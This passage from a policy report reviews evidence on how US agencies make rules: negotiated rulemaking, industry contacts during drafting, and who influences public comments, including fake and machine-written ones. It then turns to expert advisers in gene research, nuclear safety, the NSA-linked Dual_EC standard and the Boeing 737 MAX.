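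People may also think well of an agreement because they worked hard for it. Freeman and Langbein answer that acceptance has value whatever its psychological cause. That is a fair point about acceptance, but it does not make satisfaction better evidence of the rule's quality.

Participants had very unequal resources. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, and state governments spent $2,260, though spending varied so much that the differences were not statistically significant. In 70% of business answers, respondents indicated that they had all the information they needed, compared with none of the answers from environmental groups. Environmental groups also found it harder to decide whether to join, and 41% of their representatives thought they had little or no effect on the proposed rule, compared with 8% for general business.

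Smaller groups complained of similar disadvantages in ordinary rulemaking, so negotiation may not make them worse. But a seat on a negotiating committee can require months of meetings, compared with days to write a comment. Even when a committee looks balanced, one side may still be unable to check the other's figures.

### Which rules agencies choose to negotiate

Agencies mostly choose which rules to negotiate, so any difference in results may come from that choice rather than from negotiation itself. Coglianese thinks this bias favours negotiation. The Act tells agencies to look for rules with few parties, who will negotiate in good faith and are likely to agree, and such rules should also draw fewer lawsuits. The EPA never negotiated its most sweeping rules, such as national air-quality standards. It decided against negotiating a rule on fuel additives because key parties would not support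 negotiating, and it gave up on talks about a nitrogen oxides rule. Both rules later ended up in court.

There is some evidence the other way. Kerwin and Langbein scored rules by how many issues and opposing sides the participants could identify, and negotiated rules were more complex, scoring 4.1 against 2.5 for other rules. Some participants said the EPA had chosen to negotiate because there was so much conflict. If agencies send their most tangled disputes to negotiation, it would be a good result for negotiated rules to face lawsuits about as often as other rules. The score is hard to interpret, however, because people who have spent months in talks can probably name more issues.

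Coglianese points to a fairer test, in which agency staff would nominate suitable rules and a lottery would decide which ones to negotiate. No agency had tried it when he wrote.

### Compulsory talks at the Education Department

Congress requires the Education Department to negotiate its rules on student aid unless the secretary finds that doing so is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 1996 the department had finished six negotiated rules, on student aid and other subjects, in an average of 415 days. That was less than half the EPA's average, yet the department reported no significant saving of time over its ordinary process.

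In the summer of 2025 the department convened a committee on Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining debt of borrowers who have worked for ten years in government or for non-profit groups. The department wanted to exclude employers with a "substantial illegal purpose", including those it judged to be helping people break immigration law. The committee, which included representatives of borrowers, colleges and states, met for three days without reaching consensus. The department then proposed its own text, and the final rule in October 2025 kept the exclusion. States, cities and non-profit groups sued within days.

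A second committee that autumn had to apply new limits on student loans. Congress had capped total borrowing at $200,000 for students pursuing professional degrees and $100,000 for other graduate students, so the committee had to decide which degrees were professional. Its members did agree on a list of eleven fields, which included medicine, law and theology but not nursing. The department had started with ten fields named in an older regulation, and the members added clinical psychology. In January 2026 the department published the agreed definition as its proposed rule.

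The seats on that committee represented groups such as borrowers and types of college, but none represented nurses. Nursing organizations protested as soon as they learned of the list. A third committee, which met in December 2025 and January 2026, agreed on grants for short job-training courses and on tests of whether graduates earn enough for their courses to remain eligible for federal loans.

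Two of the three committees reached consensus, but that is weak evidence that negotiation improved the rules. A member who refused to sign would have left the department free to write the text alone, and the loan-forgiveness talks had just shown that it would. A member who disliked the list of professional degrees could reasonably have accepted it to get one more field added. Because the department had this strong fallback and a clear idea of what it wanted, the talks probably changed the rules less than the consensus suggests.

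### When negotiation is worth trying

Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation is most useful when an agency can easily identify the right parties, those parties are likely to make concessions and build rapport, and ordinary rulemaking has become too slow. The evidence is strongest for the first condition, because outsiders sued over the Grand Canyon and furniture rules and nurses objected to the student loan list. The number of parties matters less than whether any are missing. One successful EPA negotiation had 31 participants, but 35% of the people Kerwin and Langbein interviewed thought at least one affected interest had no representative.

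The case for a credible fallback rests mainly on reasoning, since no study has compared talks in which the agency was ready to act alone with talks in which it was not. The evidence on deadlines is also mostly advice from practitioners, who say that parties put off concessions until they have to make them. But a deadline can be too tight, as when the FDA ruled out negotiating food-labelling rules because Congress had left it too little time. The deadline should probably be one the parties cannot move, but far enough away for the weaker parties to study the evidence.

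A general rule on testing frontier models meets few of these conditions. The people it would protect have no obvious representative, and an agency that relies on developers for its knowledge of testing has a poor fallback if talks fail. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI without needing every participant's consent, so no participant could veto it. A US agency could more sensibly negotiate a narrower matter, such as the form and timing of incident reports, after publishing its own workable draft. It would have to pay for technical help for the safety groups, because otherwise only the developers could check the claims being negotiated.

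## Who shapes a rule before and during public comment

Agencies negotiate very few of their rules with outside groups. For the rest, staff write the proposal after talking to whomever they choose. Since the proposal limits what comments can change, those early conversations can matter more than the comment period.

### Contacts during drafting

After an agency publishes a proposed rule, courts expect it to put the material it receives about the rule in the public docket. Some departments, including Transportation, also require a written summary of any private conversation. No such restriction covers the period before publication, when staff draft most of the rule's content, so researchers usually have little record of that stage.

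The EPA kept a record of its contacts with outsiders while it developed limits on toxic air pollution from large industrial plants. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) uses these logs to trace 90 of the rules, each covering a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA had an average of 178 contacts per rule before it published a proposal. About 170 were with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Roughly half of the industry contacts were answers to the EPA's own requests for information. The other 84 per rule were informal meetings, calls and letters, more than twice the number of comments the average rule later received from all commenters.

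The EPA needed the companies' help because the Clean Air Act required it to base each limit on the best-performing plants in an industry, and the companies had the data. One official told Coglianese that without early help from industry the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". A company employee described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, then giving it to the EPA before the agency had started its own work.

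Public-interest groups had put their effort into getting the rules issued and left most of the content to others. The EPA issued 73% of these rules under court orders, after lawsuits over missed statutory deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues think public-interest groups brought most or all of those suits. A deadline suit is cheap and nearly always succeeds. Toxic emissions from large plants had been effectively unregulated before 1990, so almost any rule was a gain.

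The contact counts measure access, not influence, and a company that answers an EPA questionnaire is not necessarily lobbying. The EPA had no duty to log these contacts, so the record is incomplete, though former staff said the gaps did not favour either side. Nobody has a draft from before the contacts began, so nobody can tell how they changed the proposal. The logs do show that the EPA heard almost entirely from like-minded advisers while it was deciding what to propose. According to Krishna and Morgan, extra experts add nothing in that situation. Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because scholars regard it as resistant to cosy relationships with industry, which suggests that the procedure, rather than weak staff, produced the imbalance.

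### Does private contact work?

In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) tried to measure the effect of private contact. The study covers 19 rules at seven transport agencies. Each rule began with an advance notice asking the public for ideas. Yackee's team telephoned people who had responded to the notices and asked whether they had also spoken privately with officials. Of the 126 who answered that question, 49 had, mostly face to face. The team then checked whether each person had wanted more or less regulation and whether the agency had moved in that direction.

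People who had private contact with officials had an 82% chance of getting the shift they wanted, compared with 58% for those who didn't. The difference remained after Yackee controlled for contacts with Congress, plans to sue, age and education. People with private contact were also more likely to have given officials data or draft wording, which is a plausible reason for their success.

This evidence is weaker than it would be with 126 independent interviews. Everyone who wanted less regulation on the same rule won or lost together, so the study has closer to 19 cases. Lobbyists may also seek out officials who already agree with them. Agencies use advance notices to invite participation, so these rules may have been unusually open to outsiders.

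The agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules, six of them before publishing a proposal. On the withdrawn rules, private contact was associated with a gain of 41 percentage points in the chance of getting the desired result, compared with 18 points on the finished rules. The samples are small, and Yackee calls the results only suggestive. But a study that starts from published proposals would miss the six rules withdrawn earlier, and withdrawal is the best outcome for an industry that wants no rule.

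Industry dominated private contact at the EPA but not at the transport agencies. Of the people who reported such contact at the transport agencies, 39% were government officials, mostly from state transport departments, and 31% were from businesses. The officials also rated their own influence higher than businesses rated theirs. State departments build and maintain roads, so they have both expertise and a stake in the rules. For the EPA's air-toxics rules, companies had most of the knowledge. An agency writing rules for frontier models would be closer to the EPA's position, since few public bodies have built such a model.

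When an agency uses an exception to notice and comment, outsiders it did not consult during drafting can later object only in court. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) warns that such actions can have lasting effects even if a court later finds them unlawful, for example by extending compliance deadlines to the benefit of some regulated industries.

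### Meetings at the White House

OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules, publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, examined about ten years of these records. Around 65% of the outside participants represented regulated industries, about five times the number from public-interest groups.

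Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). They found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied the office. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but they found no such effect when only public-interest groups did. Controversial rules probably attract both more meetings and more changes, so some of this association would exist even if the meetings had no effect. That explains less well why business and public-interest groups had different results, though OIRA's job of questioning costs may make it more receptive to business concerns regardless of who lobbies.

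### Information capture

In 2010 Wendy Wagner, lead author of the air-toxics study, coined the term "information capture" for the control a party gains over rules through the volume and technical complexity of the information it supplies. This kind of control requires no bribes, threats or friendly officials.

Courts judge a rule on the record that was before the agency, and a party that fails to raise an objection during the comment period generally cannot raise it in court. In 2004, a federal appeals court rejected several challenges by public-interest groups to an air-toxics rule because the groups had not filed written comments on those points. A careful company therefore submits everything it might later need, and the agency has to consider all of it, however long.

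Opponents then have to read the same material before they can answer it. Suppose a developer files 4,000 pages on the imaginary AI testing rule, and a safety group has two people who can each read 50 pages a day. Reading the filing once would take them 40 working days, or eight weeks, nearly all of a 60-day comment period. If the group gives up, the agency will face detailed objections and a credible threat of a lawsuit from only one side. It can reduce its legal risk by making concessions to that side, and every step would be lawful. This can happen without anyone intending it, so information capture would often fail Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent.

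There is some evidence that organized groups write comments to build the rulemaking record. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent very long ones apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry claims were mainly about costs and other economic effects and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority, the two subjects that agencies are most obliged to answer. Individuals spread their claims over many subjects.

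This finding supports only part of Wagner's theory, though Spangher and colleagues take it as large-scale support. Industries bear the costs of rules, so they would write about costs even if no court ever read a docket. To test the theory's central claim, that volume and complexity drive other groups away, researchers would have to compare similar rules whose records differed in length and see who stopped commenting. Public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the air-toxics rules, which fits the claim, but they may simply have been short of money.

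### Whose comments change the text

Most rules receive few public comments. At the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, held by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, one speaker put the median at about 12 comments per rule and said the most common number was zero. When a rule draws so little response, a few well-prepared letters from one industry may be the whole public record.

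In 1998, Marissa Martino Golden examined 11 rules from three agencies and found no undue business influence, although businesses filed many of the comments. In 2006, however, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments and found that agencies changed their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted but did not do the same for other groups. Business did better as its share of the comments rose.

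The later study deserves more weight because 11 rules are too few to reveal a moderate bias. But it measures only the general direction of change, and businesses usually ask for less regulation. If an agency trims its proposals for its own reasons or at the White House's request, businesses will look influential.

The air-toxics rules followed the same pattern. Industry filed 81% of the comments on the average rule, and public-interest groups filed 4%. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Of the changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

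These figures need some caution because Wagner and colleagues relied on the EPA's own summary of the comments, which rarely named the commenter, so they assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They could not tell large changes from small ones. Their coders often disagreed, especially about requests to strengthen rules, where the reliability score was 0.36, well below the usual standard of 0.75. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, but it also rose with the number of public-interest comments, probably because contested rules attract more comments from both sides and more changes. Deleting a requirement is also legally safer than adding one, since nobody can complain that a deletion came as a surprise. This would tilt changes towards industry even if the EPA treated every comment alike.

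*When Will They Listen?* covers 708 issues that commenters raised on 12 major rules. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues. They did so more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for a change of substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change of policy.

Who joins in a comment also seems to matter. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different kinds of organization. This fits the theory of advice. A joint request from a manufacturer and a consumer group that usually disagree is unlikely to serve only one of them, whereas a request from ten manufacturers might serve only manufacturers.

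Groups with fewer resources do worse in public comment. Using a hand-coded random sample of 182 rulemakings, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* finds that tribal governments and local environmental-justice groups, which represent communities exposed to pollution, are among the least likely to get the substance of what they ask for. This may be because they ask for larger changes, which are harder to make after a proposal is out. Critics also suspect that companies gain influence by hiring former officials, but researchers who tested this found no measurable gain. Such hires might still help companies during drafting, which studies of comments do not cover.

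### Why the counts seem to conflict

Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. This seems to conflict with the work of Spangher and colleagues, whose data include 22,400 final rules. They describe agencies as broadly responsive because agencies copied wording from about a tenth of the comments matched to modified provisions and a quarter of those matched to added ones.

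Both findings can be true because they count different things. Suppose the agency with the AI testing rule cites 90 comments and changes the binding text in line with 30 of them. Love would record no change for two-thirds of the citations. If 20 of those 30 comments concern provisions the agency modified, and it copies wording from two of them, Spangher and colleagues would record direct borrowing from 10% of the 20. The other ten comments persuaded the agency to delete something, so there was no wording to copy.

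The two datasets agree fairly well where they overlap. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered and partly agreed with another 11%, which together is close to Love's one-third. Agencies used the commenter's wording 74% of the time when they agreed and 2.6% of the time when they disagreed.

Agencies answer many comments without acting on them, partly because they have a duty to respond. Levin (2025) recounts that courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, and that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself. Tran and colleagues report Love's finding that agencies cite and reject comments from well-resourced groups in particular. A company cited many times in a rule's preamble may therefore have lost most of its arguments.

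The figures also depend on how researchers decide that a provision has changed. Leahey found that only one-third of proposed obligations survived (*Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*), while Spangher and colleagues put survival at 57%. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) extended Leahey's method with a language model, partly because his version can miss a requirement that the agency reworded without changing its effect. They applied the extended method to 36 EPA rulemakings, 29 of which yielded usable requirements. The table shows what happened to the proposed requirements in the two larger projects.

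| Researchers | Kept as proposed | Edited or modified | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues, 44 agencies | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| Fan and Yao, EPA only | 48% | 50% | 2% |

The two teams agree that about half the requirements reach the final rule unchanged. They disagree about the other half, and differences between agencies are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A heavily rewritten requirement can count either as one modified provision or as one dropped and one added. This choice affects how much influence commenters appear to have, because agencies borrow wording more often for added provisions than for modified ones. The safest reading is that agencies sometimes adopt commenters' words, but the measured share depends on the method.

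Fan and Yao also found that the EPA revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. When they compared requirements within the same rule, the difference became too uncertain to rely on. Some of the gap therefore probably exists because controversial rules change more throughout, including in places nobody mentioned. Requirements with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter.

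Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed requirements, so at least 89% of the requirements that the EPA revised had no matching comment. Fan and Yao suggest that most revisions resulted from White House review, deadlines, lawsuits and staff reconsidering their proposals. The 89% figure is probably too high, because more than half of the EPA's comments arrive only as attachments, and Fan and Yao could include only a sample of these. Organizations often use attachments, and the missing ones are likely to contain detailed comments on individual requirements. Even so, a study that credits commenters with every change between the proposed and final rule will overstate their influence.

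### The evidence in AI dockets

Agencies have issued few binding rules on AI, so most of the public record consists of answers to requests for information. Tran and colleagues collected 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies and counted the sources cited in each of the 2,664 comments that were at least two pages long and not copies of a campaign letter.

Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but only individuals cited less. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

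Trade associations, which speak for many of the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and government documents about twice as often. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations. Counting the two separately makes industry as a whole look less well equipped to argue its case than it is.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to rely on their own research, as food companies had in an earlier study of public-health consultations. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, no more than other groups did. Just 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Of businesses' own research articles cited in their comments, 64% had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

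Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of information capture by industry. This is evidence against the simple picture of companies burying regulators in studies, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory. Her theory is about volume, and the researchers removed most differences in volume by holding comment length constant. They also left out every attachment after the first, which is where a company trying to overwhelm an agency would put its technical reports. A company's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which need no citation. A long list of sources also doesn't make a comment balanced, since advocates of all kinds can choose studies that suit them.

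The research also measures only the evidence that commenters supplied. Many of these dockets have not led to a regulation, so nobody can yet check whether the better-documented comments had more effect. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. If AI regulators do too, universities and civil society groups are in a stronger position during the comment period than one would expect from their budgets. Companies have the advantage in private meetings and lobbying, which leave no comparable record of citations.

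### Mass comments and machine-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Spangher and colleagues counted about 25 million comments on the proposal. The New York attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people without their consent. One college student who opposed repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

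The fake comments do not seem to have decided the outcome. The commission repealed the rules, as it had proposed to do before the comments arrived. Unusually, it cited individual comments by number, which allowed Cassandra Handan-Nader to trace about 1,200 links between comments and the agency's responses. Spangher and colleagues, who also counted responses to groups of comments, found roughly nine times as many. Even the larger figure is tiny compared with the 25 million comments. Tran and colleagues cite research that found mass comment campaigns in general had little measurable influence on final rules.

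Agencies can ignore most campaign letters because the law requires them to consider arguments, not count votes. Identical letters are also easy to group, so staff need to answer each argument only once. The fake letters still did harm because they used people's names without permission and made it harder to learn what the public thought about an issue that many people cared about.

Language models make it easy to word each letter differently, so software that looks for copies misses them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. When Weiss asked people to tell the machine's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency and withdrew his comments. In May 2024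 the House of Representatives passed a bill on managing mass and computer-generated comments, but it did not become law.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether models could also reproduce public comments. They gave models the proposals from 558 dockets, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. Depending on the model, only 18% to 30% of its points matched a point a person had made. The models matched people's style and ways of arguing much more closely.

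About 86% of the claims generated by the model GPT-5 mini were requests for a modification, compared with 44% of human claims. About 5% opposed the proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. The model's claims used procedural arguments four times as often as human claims did and almost never drew on personal experience. Most models' stances were closest to those of government or industry commenters and furthest from those of labour unions. Prompting a model to write as a union member changed its stance more than its arguments, and its claims still seldom included the safety concerns that made up three-quarters of real unions' claims.

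The test has two limits. The newest model in it, GPT-5, dates from August 2025 and is far behind the best models of December 2026. Giving GPT-5 facts from other dockets raised its matches from 18% to 25%, so better access to information might close part of the gap. The researchers also measured how closely the models' points resembled human comments, not how useful they were. More than half of the models' points made a new argument about a subject that people had raised, and some of those arguments may have been good.

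The results matter most for agencies that use models to read comments, which at least seven federal agencies do to some extent. A summarizing tool with the same tendencies as the tested models could turn a union's account of injuries into a remark about procedure, and staff who read only the summary would not know the meaning had changed. The test did not cover summaries, so an agency would have to check its own tool against comments that staff had read in full.

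A flood of competent technical comments probably poses a greater risk of information capture than a flood of fake letters. An agency can set aside a million letters that make the same point, but it must consider a thousand comments that each make a different, plausible one. AI models make such comments easier to write for everyone, including the companies that already file the most, but they also make them faster to review. The safety group with two employees could now have a model go through the developer's 4,000 pages in an afternoon and pick out the claims worth checking. The group would still need access to the developer's system, or to someone else who had tested it, to find out whether those claims were true.

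## Four technologies in which experts advised, checked or wrote the rules

Regulators often have as much trouble as a small safety group in checking what a company tells them. Four American cases differ in how much power outside experts had and how much regulators could check for themselves. Scientists drafted the safety rules for their own genetic research. A permanent committee reviews the safety of nuclear reactors. An intelligence agency supplied part of a cryptographic standard. An aircraft manufacturer's engineers approved much of a plane that their employer wanted to sell.

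### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to advise its director. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up strict limits to follow until they understood the risks.

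With the committee's help, the NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines that bound the researchers it funded, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. The first version, in 1976, sorted experiments by estimated risk, required precautions to match, and banned a few kinds. The NIH director, not the committee, made the decisions, and the NIH could cut off money to a laboratory that broke the rules.

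The committee's first members were nearly all scientists, and their support for strict rules was fairly believable because the rules restricted work that they or their colleagues wanted to do. But they may also have hoped to avoid a law, since Congress considered several bills on the research in the late 1970s, though it passed none. Scientists had also chosen which risks to discuss at Asilomar, which dealt mostly with accidental escapes and hardly at all with deliberate misuse or the ethics of changing human genes. In 1978 Health Secretary Joseph Califano enlarged the committee and added members of the public.

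The NIH soon loosened the guidelines, exempted some experiments and handed more of the reviewing to local bodies. Most researchers wanted this, so their word alone would have been a poor reason to do it. But the NIH employed many biologists who could judge the evidence, and every laboratory that worked with recombinant DNA was adding to it. By 1982 the research had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. That outcome supports the decision to loosen the rules, but it is weak evidence on whether the original rules were right, because they may have prevented accidents or may only have slowed research.

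The committee then began reviewing plans to transfer genes into people. The first came from the NIH's own scientists, who wanted to put a marker gene into immune cells and return the cells to cancer patients. When the committee split over the plan in 1988, the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, refused to proceed without unanimity. In *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, one of the researchers recalls finding this requirement strange, since even their own group was almost never unanimous on anything contentious. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, then sued over the quality of the review. The NIH settled, and the first patient received the cells in May 1989.

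Wyngaarden's demand came close to giving every doubter a veto. That would be a bad rule for most committees, but the NIH was judging its own staff, and the demand made them provide more evidence.

From 1995 the NIH and the FDA jointly chose which trials the committee would review. A patient's death in a gene-therapy trial in 1999 brought more scrutiny, but the Institute of Medicine later advised limiting the committee's reviews to truly novel trials, because other regulators already covered safety and ethics. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how the NIH in 2016 let ethics boards and biosafety committees at the research institutions decide whether a trial needed national review. In 2019 the NIH replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnologies but does not review individual trials.

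Little expertise was lost, since the FDA has its own gene-therapy reviewers and such trials need its permission. The public lost more, because the committee had debated trial plans in open meetings, while the FDA reviews them in confidence.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was too little evidence to be confident that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission issued the construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advice private. In response, Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act in 1957 and required it to review reactor licence applications and report on them publicly.

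Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The accident harmed nobody outside the plant. The committee had been right that nobody knew enough about the design, but it had not predicted that fault, so the accident only partly vindicates it.

Today the committee has a statutory duty to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Members are specialists in subjects such as fuels, accident analysis and human factors. Many built their careers in the nuclear industry, its laboratories or the university departments that train its engineers, so they may share a sympathy for nuclear power. But they serve as special government employees, and conflict-of-interest law bars them from working on licences in which they have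 a financial stake.

The NRC does not depend on the committee for its technical knowledge. Its own engineers examine an application and write a safety evaluation, and the committee then questions both the engineers and the company. The committee can recommend against a licence, but the commission decides.

The review of NuScale's small reactor shows how hard it is to measure the effect of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In July 2020 the committee recommended certifying the design, with three matters left open: a shield wall, possible leaks through a gas-monitoring system, and the strength of the steam generator's tubes. The NRC's staff agreed in August and expected more information on all three when somebody applied to build a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. But the staff had already proposed leaving those matters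 open, so the committee did not change the decision on them. Its questions may have improved the design or the staff's analysis earlier, but a final letter would not show that. No commercial plant has yet run on the design, so there is no operating record by which to judge the committee or the staff.

The role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has shrunk since 2025. That May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). By January 2026, according to the committee's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026), it was taking up problems at operating reactors only when the commission referred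 them. The commission had referred two, the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and first-of-a-kind increases in reactor power.

On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced that it would write the narrower focus into its regulations. It chose a direct final rule, which an agency publishes without first proposing it and which takes effect unless somebody files a significant objection. The rule would take effect 75 days after publication, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), so late January 2027 at the earliest.

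The House passed a bill with a similar aim three days earlier. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, the advisory committee itself could decline to review matters that do not merit its attention. But in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Harshbarger, the NRC decides which licence applications the committee reviews. That would let the NRC avoid an awkward review, as the FDA can by not calling a meeting, whereas a committee that picks its own cases can still look into something the agency would prefer to leave alone.

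Supporters of the change say that the committee wastes effort on settled questions and delays licences. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the NRC's rule. Democrats warned in July that one of the House's nuclear bills could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*).

The committee still advises on rules. The NRC is rewriting 47 regulations under the executive order, and in July the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) sent it a letter on one set of proposed changes, which would match requirements to the different risks of small, large and non-water-cooled reactors. Members had first met the staff in closed subcommittee sessions over six months. Outsiders can read the letter but not any objections members raised in those sessions, when the staff could most easily have changed the draft. In September the Senate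 Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC to explain what part the advisory committee had played in the 27 rulemakings.

### A random-number standard

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make with random-number generators. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets cryptographic standards for federal computer systems, apart from national-security ones, and many companies and foreign organizations follow them too. The law requires NIST to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more cryptographers. But the NSA also intercepts communications, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

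The NSA has given both good and bad advice, even on the same standard. In the 1970s it helped redesign part of the Data Encryption Standard, and outside researchers later realized that the change protected the standard against an attack they had not known about at the time. But the NSA also supported cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try.

In 2006 NIST published a standard approving several random-number generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC. It relies on elliptic curves, on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible in practice to work out the number from the result. The standard gave two public points, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied. At each step the generator multiplies Q by its secret number, s, and releases most of the result as random bits. It also multiplies P by s to get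 its next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose them could know a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get dsQ, which equals sP. This reveals the next secret number and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. On the standard's smallest curve, the generator left out only 16 bits of each 256-bit result, so the eavesdropper would have at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

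People working on the standard knew of this danger by 2005. In 2006 researchers also showed that the output was slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified the random-number generator. Releasing fewer bits would have fixed the bias. It would also have closed the trapdoor, because the eavesdropper would have had too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

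The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) explains why. NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff. Its staff were short of time and concentrated on the generators they understood. They thought a trapdoor unlikely, and the Defense Department was already using Dual_EC. They added a method for generating other points but recommended the NSA's, which a product had to include to pass NIST's validation programme. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote publicly about the possible trapdoor in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anybody knew the secret number.

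NIST staff later told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether its staff thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. The second question takes much less expertise to answer, and NIST could have settled it by choosing the points itself in a public random procedure.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the Dual_EC algorithm, and it withdrew its support in April 2014. Few people used the algorithm because experts had long been suspicious of it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). However, more than 50 products that had passed NIST's validation included it, and some versions of a software library from the security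 company RSA used it by default.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the reviewers, thought it highly likely that the NSA had built in a trapdoor. The trapdoor claim remains an inference because nobody has published the secret number. Whether or not the NSA had built in a trapdoor, a vendor or intruder could substitute another Q and hold the key to it. Something like this happened to Juniper Networks, which disclosed in 2015 that its firewall software contained unauthorized code. Researchers found that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of Q.

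The outside review is an example of advice under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. NIST's standing advisory committee recruited seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google and the cryptographer Ron Rivest. Since the seven were not a chartered committee, each had to write a separate report, and the standing committee then adopted its own. The standing committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, to use open competitions where appropriate, and to be able to reject the NSA's advice. It also asked NIST's managers to review the requirement to consult the NSA, and to request changes if the requirement hindered good standards. By then NIST had an elliptic-curve expert on its staff.

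### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to qualified people outside government. Under this arrangement, a group of Boeing engineers checked parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. An FAA office near Seattle supervised them and made some of the findings itself.

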